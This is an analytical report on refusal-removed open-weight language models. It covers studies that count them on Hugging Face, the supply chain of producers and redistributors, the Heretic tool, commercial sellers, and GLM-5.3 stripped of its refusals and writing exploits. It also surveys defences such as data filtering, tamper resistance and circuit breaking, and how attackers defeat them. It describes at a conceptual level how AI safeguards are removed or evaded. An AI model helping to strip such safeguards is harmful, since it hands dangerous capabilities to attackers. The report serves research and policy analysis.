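Nobody knows exactly how many refusal-removed models exist. Three studies have tried to count those on Hugging Face, but they differed on what to count, and their totals range from 3,471 to 11,598. Testing thousands of models would have cost too much, so the researchers relied mostly on names, descriptions and other details that uploaders supply.

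### Three counts

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched for repositories, the pages that hold a model's files, using terms such as "uncensored", "unfilter", "roleplay" and "role-play", and had found 8,608 by 9 September 2025. The total includes models whose makers may only have wanted better fiction. It can't show that role-players favour refusal-removed models, because the search included role-play terms.

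The repositories had about 43 million downloads in total, not many more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Download counts can also exceed the number of users, because someone who rents a fresh computer for each session may download the same model every time.

Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. In the September preprint, the unmodified models complied with 18.8% of unsafe requests and the modified ones with 74.1%. A month later, the journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) reported 19.2% and 80.0%. The later figures are more reliable because a more accurate AI model judged the answers. For the journal version, Sokhansanj tested several AI judges against 300 hand-labelled answers. The preprint's judge matched the labels on whether a model had complied 89.0% of the time, and its replacement,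 GPT-5, matched them 99.7% of the time.

Even the revised figures are not a true before-and-after comparison, because the five unmodified models were not the originals of all 20 modified ones. One of the five, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests by itself. The average for the other four was about

(5 × 19.2 − 39) ÷ 4 ≈ 14%.

The requests also varied widely, from a phishing script aimed at elderly people to a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which Chinese rules forbid but many readers would consider harmless. Still, the gap between the two groups of models is too wide for these problems to explain. The modified models failed to comply about a fifth of the time, so "uncensored" is a matter of degree.

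Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, collected 17,104 models by searching for terms such as "NSFW" and "lewd" and for the names of well-known models, then mapped which models and training data each one came from. These links help because a model fine-tuned on data known to be harmful is probably willing to produce harmful text, even if its page doesn't mention this. Software trained on labelled examples used the links to classify 11,598 of the models as uncensored. It was right on 98.9% of the labelled examples, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching.

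The difficulty is with the definition. Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. Their most downloaded example, with almost 20 million downloads, is the original Mistral 7B, a base model that they themselves describe as having no moderation. Their top ten also includes GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo, the model NovelAI launched with in 2021. These five base models had about 50 million downloads. At the reported average per model, the whole group had

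11,598 × 15,461 ≈ 179 million,

so 28% of the downloads were of five models with no refusals to remove. An early Pygmalion role-play model is in the top ten too.

Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful questions to 84 of the models and concluded that all 84 were uncensored, though on average the models answered only 69% of the questions without a recognisable phrase of refusal. The figure for 22 models with safeguards was 23%. Among the uncensored models, the rate was highest for questions about malware, at 89%, and lowest for those about adult content, at 40%. The low rate for adult content is odd because these models are often associated with erotica, but questions from a harm test may have little in common with requests for a love scene.

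The third study, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, is the most useful for understanding how the models spread, because it separates originals from copies. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026. Keyword searches found 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 sorted into 3,471 original models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges, 178 harmful datasets and about 5,400 false positives. Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

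| Study | Method | Count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Keyword search | 8,608 repositories, including copies | "Roleplay" was a search term |
| Lin and colleagues | Family links between models and datasets | 11,598 models, including copies | Counts base models that never had refusals |
| 10a Labs | Keyword search, then sorting by GPT-5 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | No human check of the sorting |

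The originals and copies in the third study add up to 11,635, almost the same as Lin and colleagues' total. This is a coincidence, since the two studies cover different periods and use different definitions. The best available estimate is that people deliberately removed a model's refusals and published the result 3,471 times, though this count leaves out everything from 2023, including Hartford's first models.

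### Producers, redistributors and applications

10a Labs describes a supply chain with three stages. Producers remove the refusals, redistributors repackage the results, and developers build applications on them.

The study found at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom published only one model. It found almost as many redistributors, at least 1,011, but three accounts made 52% of the copies. The largest describes itself as a team and takes requests from the public, in about 3,000 discussions to date. The second selected models with words such as "uncensored" in their descriptions. The third belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, only 6% of them uncensored. Only 24% of producers also repackage models, and 10a Labs saw no sign that producers coordinate with redistributors, who use automated systems to copy models uploaded by strangers.

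On average there were 2.4 copies of each original, but this varied a lot. One producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. For everyone else the average was

(8,164 − 1,800) ÷ (3,471 − 192) ≈ 1.9.

10a Labs concludes that deleting an original model does little good, because copies survive under other accounts and on other sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they studied had spread from Hugging Face to at least one of five other platforms. The argument is convincing for popular models, but less so for the many that nobody copied.

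After 10a Labs had collected its data, the second-largest redistributor's account and models disappeared from Hugging Face. This removed 936 copies, or 11% of all those recorded, which shows how much of the supply runs through a few people. Repackaging is routine work, though, and others could presumably take over. 10a Labs asserts that the removed models persist elsewhere but does not say how many a visitor could still find.

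It is less clear how much people use the copies. Sokhansanj reports that quantised versions made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, and infers that people mostly prefer the full-size files. But Sokhansanj also attributes 21.5% of all downloads to the largest redistributor, whose business is quantised copies, and the two download figures can't both be right. Sokhansanj counted repositories as full-size if they didn't state their precision, which may have misclassified many quantised copies.

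Downloads were as concentrated as the copying. Twenty accounts had 85.8% of them and five had 60.6%. (The paper's abstract gives the second figure for the top 5% of accounts. That would be 65 accounts, which could not have a smaller share than the top 20. 10a Labs repeats the slip and turns it into a share of models.)

At the last stage, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend a refusal-removed model. Hartford's Dolphin models power 30% of them. The main reason seems to be convenience, because Ollama, a program for running models at home, offers Dolphin by name. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Developers apparently take whichever suitable model is easiest to install, and most of the thousands of other refusal-removed models go unused.

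The original models increasingly come from China. 10a Labs found that Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed close to 50%. Most of these Chinese models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Sokhansanj found a similar shift, with Qwen's share doubling to 32% after March 2025 while the share of Meta's Llama fell from 66% to 45%. 10a Labs attributes the shift to availability rather than a preference for Chinese models, which is plausible because hobbyists have always used whatever good model was free.

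### What Heretic changed

In November 2025, a tool called Heretic automated abliteration, which had been public for about a year and a half. 10a Labs notes that people previously needed some knowledge of a model's internals to do it. Producers published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before Heretic, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, and one of them modified 72 kinds of base model in 79 days.

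Heretic accounted for 132 originals in its first month, or 55.5% of that month's total. The other 106 or so were close to the earlier average, so the tool seems at first to have added to the output of other methods without replacing them. In early 2026 Heretic's share was about the same, 54%. If it held throughout the period, the tool produced

338 × 0.54 ≈ 183

models a month and everything else about 155, which is well above 89. Some of those 155 may be Heretic models that nobody labelled, since 21% of originals come with no information about how they were made. Others may reflect growth that would have happened anyway.

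The fourfold increase is also partly due to how 10a Labs measured it. An average over 22 months hides any growth during that period, so the rate just before November was probably higher than 89. The data also leaves out models that their makers deleted before it was collected, which lowers the older figures more than the recent ones. But Sokhansanj saw growth slowing in the summer of 2025, which makes it less likely that output was about to surge without a new tool. Heretic very probably caused much, but perhaps not all, of the increase.

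The increase in models did not immediately increase the number of applications. Developers created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, but the rise began in mid-2025, months before Heretic was released. 10a Labs links it to improvements in Ollama. Heretic probably helped the typical user mainly by making a refusal-removed version of each new release available sooner. By itself, it did little for people who were content with a model they already had.

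Weidmann, who had developed the DRY and XTC samplers to make models' prose less repetitive, went on to write Heretic, the tool that made refusal removal routine. This does not make Heretic a role-play project, but it shows how a skill learned in one part of the hobby, changing a model's behaviour without retraining it, could carry over to another. Others had invented abliteration, and Weidmann popularised it a second time among people who had found the earlier methods too difficult.

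### How much of this is still role-play

Judging by the applications, role-play is now a small part of what refusal-removed models are used for. 10a Labs classified 76 of the 1,643 applications as erotic role-play and 16 as erotic storytelling, together 5.6%. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and some of their users surely role-play with them. The erotic applications were mostly obscure, averaging 3.7 GitHub stars, compared with about 7 for all the applications.

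These figures probably understate role-play, because role-players have little reason to write an application when they can load a refusal-removed model into SillyTavern without publishing anything. A programmer who builds a tool for testing networks is much more likely to put it on GitHub. The count measures only what developers publish, so it would also miss careful criminals, and 10a Labs acknowledges that it misses private and self-hosted use.

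Role-play is more prominent in other evidence. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, and they list erotic role-play first among the services offered. It was also one of the three main uses in 32 advertisements and posts on underground forums. But the researchers were looking for abuse, and they count erotic role-play and storytelling as two of four kinds of "cybercriminal" activity. Some of what they found involved children, which is a serious crime. The study groups this material with adults writing about adults, which is a different matter, so it cannot show how much of the use it records is harmful.

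10a Labs judged 25% of applications, or 411, to be explicitly malicious. This category has a similar problem. It covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", a phrase that could describe erotica. The study counts 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 malware generators. Even if every one of them was malicious, at least

411 − 266 = 145

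of the malicious applications must have been something else. The remaining 75% are not necessarily innocent, since 10a Labs calls them ambiguous.

Many role-players may not need refusal-removed models. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, where role-play was a leading use, and SillyTavern users there now choose ordinary models from large developers. Role-players helped create the demand for models that seldom refuse, and some still use them, but the supply would probably now continue without role-players.

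### Companies that sell what hobbyists gave away

Commerce and the hobby are closely connected at Venice.ai, which rents out access to 144 models. According to 10a Labs, Venice commissioned Hartford to remove the refusals from a 24-billion-parameter model by the French developer Mistral. Venice reports that the resulting model declines 2.2% of requests. After its release, the usual redistributors made 73 copies, as they would have with an amateur's model. Venice also sells a model made with Heretic. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its general uncensored model and $0.50 for the role-play version, so it evidently expects role-players to pay more.

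Other services sell subscriptions. Lin and colleagues cite reports that Muah.AI, one of the 52 websites, had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. They found that at least a quarter of the models behind such sites were used in breach of their licences.

The startup Abliteration, named after the technique, is aimed at a different market. It released its modified GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026 for offensive security work, for tests in which staff attack their own systems, and for trying out AI agents. The service costs $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). Although the company advertises the absence of refusals, it says the model still refuses to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, 商傳媒 reports. Because the company hosts the model, it can also close the accounts of people who misuse it.

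Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that an American company was making money from dangerous capabilities without oversight. An investor quoted in the same report feared a grey market in modified models for companies. No US federal policy then required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and a voluntary scheme of safety checks, announced that August, did not cover open models. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) says the product helps security teams but also creates new risks of misuse.

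### What Hugging Face allows and removes

Most of these models pass through Hugging Face, which does not ban them as a category. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, quotes Hugging Face's policy as prohibiting malicious code and content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". A model without refusals could help with all of this, as could many ordinary programs, but its maker may have designed it for something else, so the company has to decide what the model is for.

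Hugging Face can also act on new risks that its rules don't list, guided by the principle of consent. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that consent concerns what users see and how other people's identities appear. Consent is a sensible test for a fake nude picture, because a real person did not agree to it, but it is much less helpful for a language model that answers every question, where the possible victim is unknown and may never exist.

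Much of the enforcement depends on complaints. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a repository, which opens a public discussion. Lin and colleagues found that only 16.5% of the uncensored models they studied were labelled as not for all audiences.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a refusal-removed version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same creator still had several similar models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3. Users had to accept conditions before downloading that version, and its creator claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people's models that were openly advertised for attacks also remained available, including one that was claimed to have produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when asked why it had removed one model and left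 the others.

If Hugging Face removes models because of how their makers advertise them, its rule is clear but weak, because a maker can comply by changing a model's name. The models still online in November suggest that the company was not applying even this rule consistently. It handled image tools similarly. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that the site removed some tools for making fake pornography of celebrities after journalists exposed them, but kept hosting many others.

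The site's size is part of the explanation. According to Stokel-Walker, more than 6,500 models carried tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, so these are about 0.2% of the total. Hugging Face could easily find them by their tags, but deciding which ones break a rule about purpose would take far more work. Banning the tags would mostly lead people to upload the models without them.

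The decision may soon rest with Nvidia, whose chips run many of these models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), the company's chief executive, announced in September that it had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the site. He promised that the site would remain open to models "from every model builder" and that Nvidia would help improve its safety. The announcement does not mention models with their safeguards removed. As a large listed company, Nvidia has more to lose from a scandal than a startup does, but the site's value depends on developers trusting it to stay open.

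People who make these models reply that removing refusals does not show an intention to attack anyone. Weidmann, for example, has said that removal only gives people an "answering machine". This is a fair objection to treating every abliterated model as a weapon, and most of the models 10a Labs counted were probably too small to help a skilled attacker much. But the defence weakens as the original models become more capable. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, which could already exploit some browser flaws, complied with every harmful request in separate tests after its safety restrictions were removed.

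Makers also point to legitimate security work, and Hugging Face provided an example. In July 2026 an attacker using an autonomous AI agent gained access to some of the company's internal data. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests, so it turned to an open-weight model, GLM 5.2. The episode is good evidence that refusals can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence for removing them, because Hugging Face used the developer's ordinary release of GLM 5.2.

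## Safeguards meant to survive changes to the weights, 2024 to 2026

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for two more weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and wanted time to test and strengthen its safety controls.

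Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training that teaches the model to reject malicious tasks. Presumably only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights.

### GLM-5.3 without its refusals

A month later Anthropic, an American competitor, published its own tests of the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards in place.

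That comparison mainly reflects the advantage of hosting. In *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about the study, Vonk (2026) points out that two of the three techniques need access that Anthropic does not give its customers. Outsiders cannot test how long Claude's refusals would last if its weights were public.

Anthropic also edited GLM-5.3's weights. The edited version refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%. It did no worse on science questions, though tests of other models have found side effects that such questions would miss. The work took about 2,200 processor-hours, or $4,400, and Anthropic estimates that a practised team could do it for about $1,200. For comparison, training the much smaller Olmo 3 cost about $2.75 million. Other people had put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

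The danger of removing a model's refusals depends on what the model can do. In the tests that Vonk summarises, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier, succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks that involved taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 6%. GLM-5.2, the previous version, had scored zero.

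An Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

Other testers also found GLM-5.3 strong, but put it further behind the leaders. CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation centre, called it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far and estimated that it trailed the best American models by about four months. CAISI scored it at 61.1% on the Chrome exploits, against 100% for the best American result. The 61.1% is much higher than Anthropic's 12% because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit. The security firm Irregular ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, according to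 AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had not seen an openly available model do better.

The gap between open and closed models had also been narrowing before GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model matched closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

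None of these tests measures harm. By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, takes this point from Nathan Lambert, who had earlier written about model merging and saw the lack of attributed attacks as a reason not to ban open models. Three weeks later, Lambert (2026) reopened the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, responding to "Black October", a run of disclosures of critical software flaws. He describes Black October as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise.

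A month without a publicly attributed attack is weak evidence of safety, because attackers seldom announce which model they used. Disclosed flaws don't show that attacks have happened, since defenders use the same models to find flaws and fix them, a benefit that Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Vonk notes that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival. That is a reason to look for other evidence, and CAISI's assessment supports the main claim about the model's ability. Modified versions appeared so quickly that there is little doubt its refusals are easy to remove.

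### What a refusal leaves in place

Refusal training changes whether a model uses what it knows but does little to change the knowledge itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study that described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" to a model's existing abilities, which further fine-tuning can quickly bring back. Research on one common form of post-training similarly found that the training taught a model to bypass its ability to write toxic text but left that ability intact.

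*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a result in which suppressing a model's refusals made it much more willing to help with unsafe requests but hardly more capable. Its rate of compliance with those requests rose from 10% to 47%, while its score on a set of security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

The danger of removing refusals therefore depends mostly on the original model. An early role-play model with no refusals could write a convincing poisoner character even if it had learned little about poisons. A model that has learned how to break into a browser is more dangerous, and adding more refusals would not change this. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, make the safeguards harder to remove, or check before release that the model would be acceptably safe without them.

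### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tried to produce models that had never learned certain dangerous facts. They chose biology related to biological weapons, and used relatively harmless facts as a stand-in for the dangerous ones. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on all the text and some on a filtered version.

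The filter worked in two stages. A program first checked each document against a list of technical terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, then read the rest and decided which to discard. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors:

80 × 36 hours = 2,880 processor-hours,

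or about $5,800 at $2 an hour. This was less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

The team also tried a blunter filter that skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word list caught. In the last part of training, the blunt filter removed 9.36% of documents and the two-stage filter removed 4.96%. By the second stage's judgement, then, almost half of what the word list caught was harmless:

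(9.36 − 4.96) ÷ 9.36 ≈ 47%.

The filter that takes less compute may discard a lot of ordinary biology. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but standard tests may miss subtler losses.

Ignorance of this material was hard to measure. The usual test has four options per question, so random guessing should score 25%, but the researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

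The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models remained resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps and often within a few dozen. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, the kind of harmless training that can weaken refusals, did not restore the knowledge either.

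However, 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which at $2 an hour costs

17 × 2 × $2 = $68.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining the training text. The documents they used and the related test questions had cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to write. If they are right, undoing the filtering requires expert knowledge, which few hobbyists have, more than computing power. The argument is weaker against a government or a well-funded group, or where the missing text is easy to find online.

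The main gap in filtering is that it does not stop a model from drawing on information supplied at the time of use. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about biology. A model connected to a search engine could get the same help. The researchers reply that a person with a search engine could have read the passage without the model. This is true for a single fact, but less reassuring when a model can combine many documents or explain one the user would not understand.

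The researchers also rewrote the dangerous documents with errors and added these versions to the training text, to teach the models falsehoods. This worked no better than filtering alone and often increased the models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject.

Filtering pretraining data probably works better against some dangers than others. Two other studies removed toxic or otherwise harmful text, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to obey or rudeness, which a model can learn from almost any text.

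This distinction should suit role-players. A model that knows nothing about weaponising a virus can still play a murderer or write a love scene, and it has less need to interrupt the story with a refusal. Filtering is less promising against hacking. GLM-5.3 improved by practising, and much of what it needs to attack a program it also needs to repair one. A filter strict enough to prevent hacking would probably make the model poor at programming.

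All these results come from small models that were tested on multiple-choice questions and not trained as assistants. Several leading developers have said that they filter their pretraining data, but when *Deep Ignorance* appeared, none had explained in detail what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, so it cannot help with a model that is already public.

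### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers would prefer a safeguard they could add to a finished model. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed one called TAR, short for tamper-attack resistance. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to do harm, then adjusts the original model to make the same attack less effective. The developer hopes the model will also resist attacks that were not simulated.

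In later tests, two groups found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Poor fluency would be an especially serious drawback in a model meant for fiction. O'Brien and colleagues then left TAR out of their comparison because it was delicate and took a lot of compute.

O'Brien and colleagues instead tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful subjects scramble its internal activity. The model may then fail to produce a useful answer even when it doesn't refuse. They also tested a version that, like TAR, trains against a simulated attacker, but this attacker disturbs the model's internal activity rather than its weights.

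Before any tampering, circuit breaking suppressed dangerous biology knowledge about as well as filtering the pretraining data did, without requiring the developer to pretrain the model again. But fine-tuning quickly undid it, even on Wikipedia text. An attacker would therefore not need any dangerous data, and a hobbyist training a model on romance novels might remove the safeguard without noticing.

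Circuit breaking helped with filtering's main weakness. Models with both safeguards had trouble answering even when given a passage that contained the answer. Together, the two methods stopped more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

Defences that do well in tests against fine-tuning may offer little protection against direct edits to the weights. In a study cited by Young, an attacker who could try many versions of an edit and keep the best one succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against models with such defences, compared with 99% when there was no defence.

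### Spreading refusal more widely

Abliteration relies on refusal having a simple basis inside the model, so some researchers have tried to make that basis more complex. One method trains the model to spread its refusal over more of the reply, so that removing one signal does not remove all of the refusal. According to Young, abliteration lowered the refusal rate of models trained this way by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models. Another method repeatedly suppresses the refusal signal during training so that the model learns to rebuild it. This reportedly cut the success of attacks by about 95%. A third method, which also trains the model under attack, reduced the success rate from 53% to 10%.

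These are large improvements, and they need only some extra fine-tuning. But the hardening protects the refusal and leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so an attack that gets through recovers all of it. An attacker can also fine-tune the model instead of abliterating it. Hardening also does not always spread refusal out. Researchers who examined one hardened model found that its refusal signal was about as simple as before and had only moved to a different part of the network.

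Some defences mislead the attacker instead. The Carnegie Mellon defence presented in September 2026 seems to be one of these. It plants false signals so that software looking for the refusal mechanism edits the wrong thing. This depends on attackers continuing to look for refusal in the same way, and according to Young, Heretic already has a method that works differently.

A stranger proposal is to let attackers remove the refusals but train the model to give false answers to most hazardous questions. This might waste a criminal's time, but it would also mislead a security tester with a good reason to ask, and neither could easily tell which answers were false. The false answers would probably matter less to a novelist.

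Small changes to an attack can reverse the results of tests like these, so a defence needs testing by people who want to break it. In November 2026, Young compared older and newer versions of models that developers had released and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder.

### Testing the worst version before release

A developer who doubts that any safeguard will last can build the dangerous version of a model privately and measure what it can do. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers used the company's own training methods to fine-tune the larger model to maximize its capabilities in biology and hacking. For biology, they also let it browse the web, which can supply knowledge that data filtering keeps out of a model's training.

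The result was still weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and below the level at which the company's rules call for stronger safeguards. It was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology. OpenAI concluded that the release would not add much to what attackers could already do.

This test is more informative than counting how often the ordinary model refuses, because it measures the model that attackers would end up with. It also gives the developer a chance to withhold the weights. But it adds no protection to a model that passes, and it requires skilled staff and a lot of computing power, which small developers may not have.

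The test can also underestimate the danger. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers' attacks set only a lower limit on what a model might do, because someone else may find a better attack. Public weights stay available while training methods and the tools around a model improve, so a test from August 2025 may not show what the same weights can do two years later.

Another weakness of comparing a new model with existing open-weight ones is that small increases in danger can add up. If every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the accepted level of danger rises with each release. The comparison is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already public, but it is much less useful for deciding how capable open models should become.

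Judging by CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.3 had no equally capable open rival at release, so Z.ai could not use this defence. Anthropic built and tested the worst version about a month after the weights came out. Removing the refusals cost Anthropic $4,400, so Z.ai could have afforded to do the same during its two-week delay and see what remained. The result would have mattered only if the company was willing to cancel the release.

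## What the record implies for forecasts about future open models

Predictions about safeguards on open-weight models often treat four events as one: someone finds a way to remove a safeguard, the method becomes easy to use, someone packages the results for home use, and people use them to cause harm. Years can pass between these events, and they don't always happen in that order.

The finding behind abliteration became public in April 2024, and about 18 months later Heretic reduced the work to a single command. The largest redistributor that 10a Labs describes in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* was already packaging models in January 2024, when the study's data begin, so abliterated models entered an existing distribution system.

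Harm is much harder to date. The best-documented case involves images rather than text. By late 2025, altered open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Casper (2025) explains in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that offenders prefer them because they run offline, where almost nobody can moderate the content. These offenders needed only the model's output, whereas a hacker also needs a target and a poisoner also needs materials. One case is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that harm comes soonest when the output is itself harmful.

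The steps that precede harm from a new model can now take less than a week. Modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026) reports that the startup Abliteration launched its own version on Monday 31 August. That was roughly three days after Z.ai published the weights.

The wait for a capable open model was far longer. Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that GLM-5.3 nearly equalled in Anthropic's browser test, dates from April 2026. Counting from the middle of that month, about 135 days passed before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. If removing the refusals took another week, it accounted for only

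7 ÷ (135 + 7) ≈ 5%

of the total delay. Other testers put GLM-5.3 further behind the closed models, which would make the share smaller still. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. AISI calls this gap preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Refusals add very little to it.

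### How long each technique took to spread

The table gives the diffusion lag for each of the main cases, from the first dated public version to known use by another group.

| Technique | First public version | Use by another group | Lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out reasoning | July 2020 | Google's paper, January 2022 | 18 months | None shown (separate discoveries) |
| LoRA | June 2021 | Hundreds of thousands of add-ons by November 2023 | 29 months at most | Researchers to hobbyists and companies |
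| Character cards | By February 2023 | Companion software, undated | Unknown | Hobbyists to software makers |
| Equal position compression | June 2023 | Meta's paper, June 2023 | 2 weeks or less | None shown (separate discoveries) |
| Stretching that grows with the text | Summer 2023 | Alibaba's Qwen 7B, by 31 August 2023 | About 2 months at most | Hobbyists to a laboratory |
| YaRN | August 2023 | DeepSeek, 2024; OpenAI, August 2025 | 4 to 16 months; 23 months | Hobbyists turned researchers to laboratories |
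| Min-p | By November 2023 | Hugging Face's code library, May 2024 | At least 5 months | Hobbyists to general software |
| TIES merging | June 2023 | MergeKit, by November 2023 | Under 6 months | Researchers to hobbyists |
| Layer stacking | August 2023 | Upstage and 01.AI, by the end of 2024 | 16 months at most | Hobbyists to companies |
| Abliteration | April 2024 | Popular guide, June 2024; about 600 models during 2024 | 47 days; 8 months at most | Researchers to hobbyists |

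An average of these lags would mean little. Several are upper limits because they end when someone recorded a use rather than when the use began. There is no evidence that the ideas of written-out reasoning or equal compression passed from one group to the other. In the remaining cases, ideas passed in both directions, and neither direction was clearly faster.

Whether hobbyists adopt a method seems to depend more on available software than on who had the idea. TIES reached them through MergeKit, min-p through llama.cpp, and abliteration first through FailSpy's library and then through Heretic. In each case, a few people wrote a program that let everyone else use the method without understanding it. The release date of such a program therefore probably predicts routine use better than the date of the discovery, though this pattern comes only from programs that people adopted.

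### What the cases leave out

The table lists techniques that worked. Hobbyists tried many others, most of which left no record. A few failures are known, such as kaiokendev's early attempts at longer context and the little-used eta sampler. Without a count of the failures, nobody can use the table to estimate the chance that a new hobby technique will spread.

The selection problem is less serious for forecasts about refusals, because every release of a model is a new trial. But 10a Labs searched for altered models, so a release that everyone had left alone, or had failed to alter, would not appear in its data. A better study would start from a list of notable releases and record how long each one's refusals lasted. Suppose it covered 20 releases and found that all 20 had lost their refusals within a month. The result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of up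 to

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

that the next model would hold out longer. Even that limit assumes that the next model resembles the previous 20, which is exactly what developers of new defences hope to change.

Refusal removal also differs from the hobbyists' own inventions because the current method came from safety research. The history of samplers and context windows is therefore little help in predicting where the next way of removing a safeguard will come from, but it does show that hobbyists can turn a published finding into working software within weeks. Forecasters should follow what researchers publish as closely as what role-players want.

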